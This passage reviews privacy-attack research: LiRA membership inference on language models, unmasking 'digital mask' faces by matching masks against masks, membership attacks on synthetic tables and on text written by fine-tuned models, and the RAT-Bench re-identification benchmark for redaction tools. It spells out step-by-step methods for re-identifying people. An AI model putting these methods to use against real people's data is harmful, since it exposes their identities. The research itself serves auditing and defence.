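Traps and canaries are artificial, but most people want to know about text that nobody prepared for detection. Hayes and colleagues, including Meeus, measured how well an attacker with almost unlimited computing power could tell whether ordinary web pages were in a model's training data.

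They used LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack. The attacker trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of texts. Any given text $x$ is then in the training data of about half the models and missing from the rest. The attacker records the loss of every reference model on $x$ and fits one bell curve to the models that trained on it and another to those that didn't. If the target model's loss on $x$ is $\ell$, the score is

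$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(\ell)}{p_{\text{out}}(\ell)}$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the heights of the two curves at $\ell$. Say the losses average 2.9 for models that trained on the text and 3.0 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target's loss is 2.92, the score is about 1.35, meaning that this loss is 1.35 times as likely if the target trained on the text. That is slight evidence of membership. Because every text serves as its own comparison, LiRA isn't misled by clichés, which have a low loss in both groups.

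The team trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they followed a common recipe of 20 training tokens per parameter and a single pass through the data. With 128 reference models per attack, the AUC was highest for the model with 85 million parameters, at 0.699. It was 0.689 at 302 million and 0.553 at 1 billion, with no steady trend by size. In a separate test, doubling the number of reference models from 256 to 512 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

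The attack did better when the team departed from normal training practice. Ten passes through the data raised the attack's AUC against a 140-million-parameter model from 0.57 to 0.80. When models of different sizes trained on the same amount of text, the larger ones were easier to attack. The ceiling of 0.7 therefore applies to small models trained in a particular way, and commercial models are far larger. But a real attacker would do worse than LiRA, because nobody outside a major developer can afford to train a hundred copies of a commercial model.

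Even when the AUC is respectable, verdicts on individual texts can be unreliable. The team trained the 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same data, changing only the random seed that sets the order of the texts. The AUC stayed close to 0.75, but the verdicts on individual texts changed. At a false positive rate of 2%, the verdicts on 18% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. Order probably explains part of this variation, since texts that came late in training were easier to detect.

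The Hubble models show the same effect of order. The finished model did not retain text that Wei and colleagues planted only in the first quarter of training, but it retained more than usual when they planted the text in the last quarter. The same number of copies also left a weaker trace in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion. An author who hides a trap on a web page cannot control when the page appears in training or how much other text the developer uses, so failing to detect the trap later would not show that the developer left the page out.

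## Privacy tests of synthetic and anonymized data

Since the first year of his PhD, Meeus has also attacked data that organisations release after disguising it or replacing it with artificial records.

### Masked faces

In *A digital mask to safeguard patient privacy* (*Nature Medicine*, 2022), Yahan Yang and colleagues described software that turns a video of an eye patient into a rendering of a three-dimensional face model. They designed it to keep the signs of disease but "irreversibly erase identifiable features". They tested it by having a face recognition program look up masked faces in a database of ordinary photographs. The program ranked the right person first only 0.5% of the time.

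Meeus, Jain and de Montjoye (2023) pointed out in *Concerns about using a digital mask to safeguard patient privacy* that an attacker could also mask the photographs and compare masks with masks. The published code was incomplete, so they used a similar face-modelling program. They tested the attack on YouTube videos of 555 people. Matching masks to ordinary pictures identified 0.7% of the people, close to the original result, while matching masks to masks identified 52%.

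Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2023) replied in the journal on the same day. They argued that each hospital could keep its face model private, so an attacker's masks would differ from the hospital's. Meeus and his co-authors had already written that privacy should not depend on keeping an algorithm secret forever. Yang's team also objected that both pictures of each person came from the same video, whereas a real attacker would not have the patient's original video. This objection is serious because two frames from one video probably show a similar expression and angle, so the 52% may be too high for an attacker who starts from a separate photograph. The reply contained no results for pictures from different videos. Yang's team also wrote that they had aimed to reduce the risk rather than eliminate it, which is a weaker claim than "irreversibly".

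Meeus wanted anonymization methods to be "extensively and, if possible, adversarially tested" before anyone shares data, Ralton reported in *More robust testing needed for privacy-preserving tools, experts show*. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) later agreed with him in *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Facial Privacy Protection for Ocular Diagnosis*, though they were promoting a rival tool.

### Synthetic tables

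A census or hospital table has one row per person. A synthetic data generator learns how the columns relate, such as how income varies with age and education, and then produces new rows. No synthetic row belongs to a real person, but an unusual person can still influence what the generator learns.

To find out whether a particular person was in the private table, an attacker builds thousands of practice tables and puts the person's record in half of them. The attacker runs the generator on each and trains a classifier to tell which synthetic tables came from data with that record. In the strongest attack, the classifier uses the number of synthetic rows that match the person on various combinations of attributes. Attacking one record took Meeus's team between 1.5 and 6 hours, so checking a table of 1,000 people could take 250 days. Auditors therefore test a handful of records, and the result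 depends heavily on which ones they pick.

Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023), in *Achilles' Heels*, proposed picking the records that least resemble any others. They scored each record $x$ by its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours $x_1, \dots, x_k$:

$$V_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d(x, x_j)$$

The score used five neighbours and a distance $d$ that is 0 for identical records and grows as records differ. On UK census data with the BayNet generator, the attack had an average AUC of 0.535 on ten random records and 0.858 on ten records selected by score. An auditor who tested only the random records would have seen almost no risk. Across two data sets and two generators, selecting records by score gave an AUC that was on average 0.072 higher than with the best earlier selection method.

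The team also attacked a generator that used differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. The attack failed at $\varepsilon = 1$, where the factor is about 2.7. It still detected some people at $\varepsilon = 10$, where the factor is about 22,000. Stronger guarantees require more noise, which makes the synthetic data less useful.

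These attacks assumed that the attacker had real data similar to the private table, which is hard to get for, say, patients with a rare disease. *Synthetic is all you need* (Guépin, Meeus and colleagues, 2023) dropped this assumption. Its attacker trains a new generator on the released synthetic table and builds the practice tables from its output. The attack was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for an attacker with similar real data. The team tested only the ten most exposed records in each data set, so the attack would probably do worse on most people. But it needs little beyond the published table, the target's record and knowledge of the type of generator. This matters legally because anonymity under EU data protection law depends on the means an attacker is "reasonably likely" to use.

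Part of the lost accuracy comes from what the team called double counting. If the target was in the private data, the released table contains a trace of them. Practice tables meant to exclude the target then contain that trace too, which makes them harder to tell apart from the tables that include the target. When the researchers artificially removed this problem, accuracy rose to 85.8%. A real attacker could not do this, because it requires a version of the release made without the target.

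### How averaging hides an exposed person

Both 2023 studies of synthetic tables followed the usual practice of testing each target in many randomly drawn tables. But an organisation releases data based on one particular table, and someone who stands out in that table may be unremarkable in another.

Suppose a clinic has a table of 1,000 patients, only one of whom is over 95. An attack on her record has an AUC of 0.90. An auditor draws nine other tables from a larger pool of patients, and each happens to include several people over 95, so the AUC there is only 0.60. The average over all ten tables is

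$$\frac{0.90 + 9 \times 0.60}{10} = 0.63$$

If the auditor sets the threshold for high risk at 0.80, the woman counts as low risk, even though the clinic is about to release data based on the one table that exposes her.

In *Lost in the Averages*, Guépin, Krco, Meeus and colleagues (2024) kept the table fixed instead. They trained the generator on it many times with different random seeds, and replaced the target with someone else in half of the runs. Across two data sets and two generators, the usual method missed between 67% and 94% of the people whom the new one rated as high risk. The 94% was for US census data and a generator called Synthpop.

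The cutoff somewhat overstates the problem, because a record whose AUC falls from 0.81 to 0.79 also counts as missed. In the Synthpop test, the two methods differed by more than 0.1 for 15% of the records. Averaging also hid how much an attacker gains from better information. With the table fixed, an attacker who knew every other record, but not whether the target was included, reached a mean AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.60 for an ordinary attacker. Under the usual method, the same knowledge raised the mean AUC only from 0.60 to 0.64. Guépin and colleagues acknowledged that few real attackers would know so much.

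### Text written by a fine-tuned model

A company could also train a language model on private messages and release only text the model generates. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus and colleagues tested what such text reveals to someone without access to the model.

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on 43,296 excerpts from film reviews and, in a separate experiment, on 120,000 news articles. They then prompted it to write the same number of new texts with the same mix of labels, such as positive and negative reviews. They also prepared 1,000 canaries per experiment and flipped a coin for each canary to decide whether to add it to the training data, usually in 12 or 16 copies. The attacker had to work out from the generated text which canaries the model had trained on.

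The best attack counted pairs of neighbouring words. It estimated the probability that word $w_j$ follows word $w_{j-1}$ as

$$P(w_j \mid w_{j-1}) = \frac{C(w_{j-1}, w_j) + 1}{C(w_{j-1}) + V}$$

where $C$ is the number of times a word or pair occurs in the synthetic text and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The 1 keeps unseen pairs from getting a probability of zero. Suppose the vocabulary has 9,900 words and "quietly" occurs 100 times, four of them before "devastating". The pair gets a probability of 5/10,000. One more "quietly devastating" raises this to 6/10,001, an increase of about a fifth. The attacker multiplies the probabilities of all the pairs in a canary and compares the result with the average for text from four reference models.

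With 12 copies of each canary, the AUC reached 0.74 for film reviews and 0.68 for news when the canaries were ordinary texts of the same kind. An attacker with access to the model itself reached 0.91 and 0.99 on the same canaries. Searching the synthetic text for passages similar to the canary worked less well, with AUCs of at most about 0.60. In another test, a canary needed 8 to 16 times as many copies to be as detectable from synthetic text as from the model.

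Auditors usually make canaries strange because models memorize surprising text better, as Meeus had found with copyright traps. The attack kept improving as the canaries became stranger when it had access to the model. With only the synthetic text, its performance improved at first but then fell towards that of random guessing.

This is because a model's next token depends on the ones before it. An attacker with access to the model can feed it the start of a strange canary and check how well it predicts the rest. But a model writing film reviews almost never produces that start by itself, so its memory of the rest almost never affects the output.

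Meeus and his co-authors designed canaries with an ordinary opening and an unusual ending. They took the first 10, 20 or 30 words from a real text and had Mistral generate the rest at a high temperature. A model trained on these canaries is fairly likely to write something like the opening, and may then drift towards the ending it memorized. The team kept the overall perplexity at about 31 so that only the position of the unusual words changed. Each canary used in training appeared 16 times in the data.

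| Ordinary opening | AUC, film reviews | AUC, news | Caught at 1% false positives, film reviews | Caught at 1% false positives, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.673 | 0.692 | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| 10 words | 0.715 | 0.646 | 5.7% | 5.3% |
| 20 words | 0.725 | 0.716 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 30 words | 0.760 | 0.710 | 6.9% | 5.5% |
| Whole text | 0.741 | 0.676 | 10.1% | 3.9% |

The best mixed design raised the AUC by 0.087 for film reviews and 0.024 for news compared with canaries that had no ordinary opening. The test used only about 500 members and 500 non-members, so the gain for news could be due to chance, as could the small advantage over wholly ordinary film reviews. The mixed design was never the best at a false positive rate of 1%, but those figures are noisy because that rate allows only about five false positives. The experiment gives good evidence that an ordinary opening helps with film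 reviews, but much weaker evidence that an unusual ending helps further.

The synthetic text rarely copied long runs of words from the canaries. On average, 29.6 of the word pairs in a 50-word film-review canary appeared somewhere in the synthetic text if the model had trained on that canary, and 28.0 if it had not. For eight-word runs, the average was 0.1 in both cases. A company that searched its synthetic text for copied sentences would therefore miss this leak.

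The attack used reference models trained on the same private data as the target, apart from the canaries. An outsider would not have that data, but the team let the attack use it because an auditor wants to know the worst case. The AUCs therefore show that information leaks into the text, but not how easily an outsider could extract it.

### Redacted text and RAT-Bench

Some organisations keep the original text and remove whatever identifies people. Developers usually judge redaction tools by the share of identifiers they remove, but this treats a person's gender as just as revealing as their date of birth. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, February 2026) instead estimates how often someone could still work out who the redacted text is about. Meeus was one of its three equal lead authors.

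The team started from anonymous records in a US census survey. For each text, they chose five of nine indirect identifiers, such as state, date of birth, race and occupation, and picked someone whose combination was rare enough to identify them correctly with at least 90% probability. They then added one made-up direct identifier, such as a name, phone number or email address, and used GPT-4.1 to work these details into a medical appointment, a chatbot conversation or a meeting. The 100 profiles were in English, at three levels of difficulty. Easy texts state the details in standard form, hard ones use slang or odd formatting, and implicit ones contain no direct identifiers and only hint at the indirect ones.

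After a tool has redacted the text, GPT-4.1 tries to infer the original details. If it gets a direct identifier right, the re-identification risk is 1. Otherwise, a statistical model estimates the risk as the chance of picking out the right person in the US population from the indirect identifiers GPT-4.1 got right. If four people share those details, the chance is about one in four. The benchmark counts a person as re-identified if the risk is above 0.2, in line with health data standards that require at least five people to share any released combination of details.

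| Tool | Easy | Hard | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redaction | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure (Microsoft) | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio (Microsoft) | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Scrubadub | 37% | 89% | 29% |
| Textwash | 39% | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's redaction prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same prompt | 48% | 64% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the same prompt | 37% | 72% | 21% |

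The percentages are the share of people the attacker could still re-identify. The average across all the tools in the main comparison was 44% for easy texts and 69% for hard ones. In easy texts, the tools removed most direct identifiers, and the remaining risk came mainly from indirect ones. In hard texts, tools such as Presidio and Scrubadub often missed direct identifiers too. These two, like Azure and Textwash, rely on named entity recognition, in which software labels names, places and similar items, often with added rules for patterns such as phone numbers. Krčo and colleagues described language models as more robust to odd formatting, but even GPT-4.1's re-identification rate more than doubled from easy to hard texts.

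The rates for implicit texts are low mostly because the attacker could infer little even without redaction. Gemini's 33% is slightly above the 32% for unredacted text, but differences of a few points mean little with 100 texts.

Azure left the lowest risk in explicit texts but also deleted a lot of harmless text. The team measured this with BLEU, a score for how much of the original wording survives. GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt kept more of the text and still reduced the risk substantially, but it needed more computation. BLEU doesn't measure whether a doctor or a developer could still use the result, and the team called for better measures of usefulness.

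Another approach has a language model attack the text, rewrite it to remove whatever it could infer, and repeat. When the team gave GPT-4.1 the exact list of attributes in the benchmark, this cut re-identification to 2% for easy texts and 18% for hard ones. With only five of the 15 attributes, chosen at random, the rates were 44% and 64%, so the method depends on knowing in advance what to hide. The best result may also overstate the protection, because GPT-4.1 was the attacker both in the tool and in the benchmark's final test.

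The researchers tried three tools on 50 easy texts in each of two other languages:

| Tool | English | Spanish | Simplified Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 16% | 14% | 14% |
| Presidio | 48% | 88% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt | 24% | 26% | 24% |

Presidio's rate nearly doubled outside English, probably because its language components are weaker there. Azure still removed too much text in the other languages.

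Longer texts are also riskier because a tool has more chances to miss something. In texts with no indirect identifiers, TEM, a tool that randomly replaces words with similar ones, left 33% of people identifiable when there was one easy direct identifier and 94% when there were five. After Presidio processed texts with nine indirect identifiers and no direct ones, 60% of people could still be re-identified.

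These rates don't apply to the average person, because the team deliberately chose people with rare combinations of details. The team also assumed that the attacker can look up those details for the whole population. But a better attacker might infer more than GPT-4.1 did. The team tried GPT-5 but didn't use it because it often refused to guess personal details, which would have made the tools look safer without making the redacted texts less revealing. As in the lab's other audits, an attack can prove that data leaks but not that it is safe. Meeus also co-authored a 2025 paper arguing that researchers should assume stronger attackers when they evaluate defences for LLMs.
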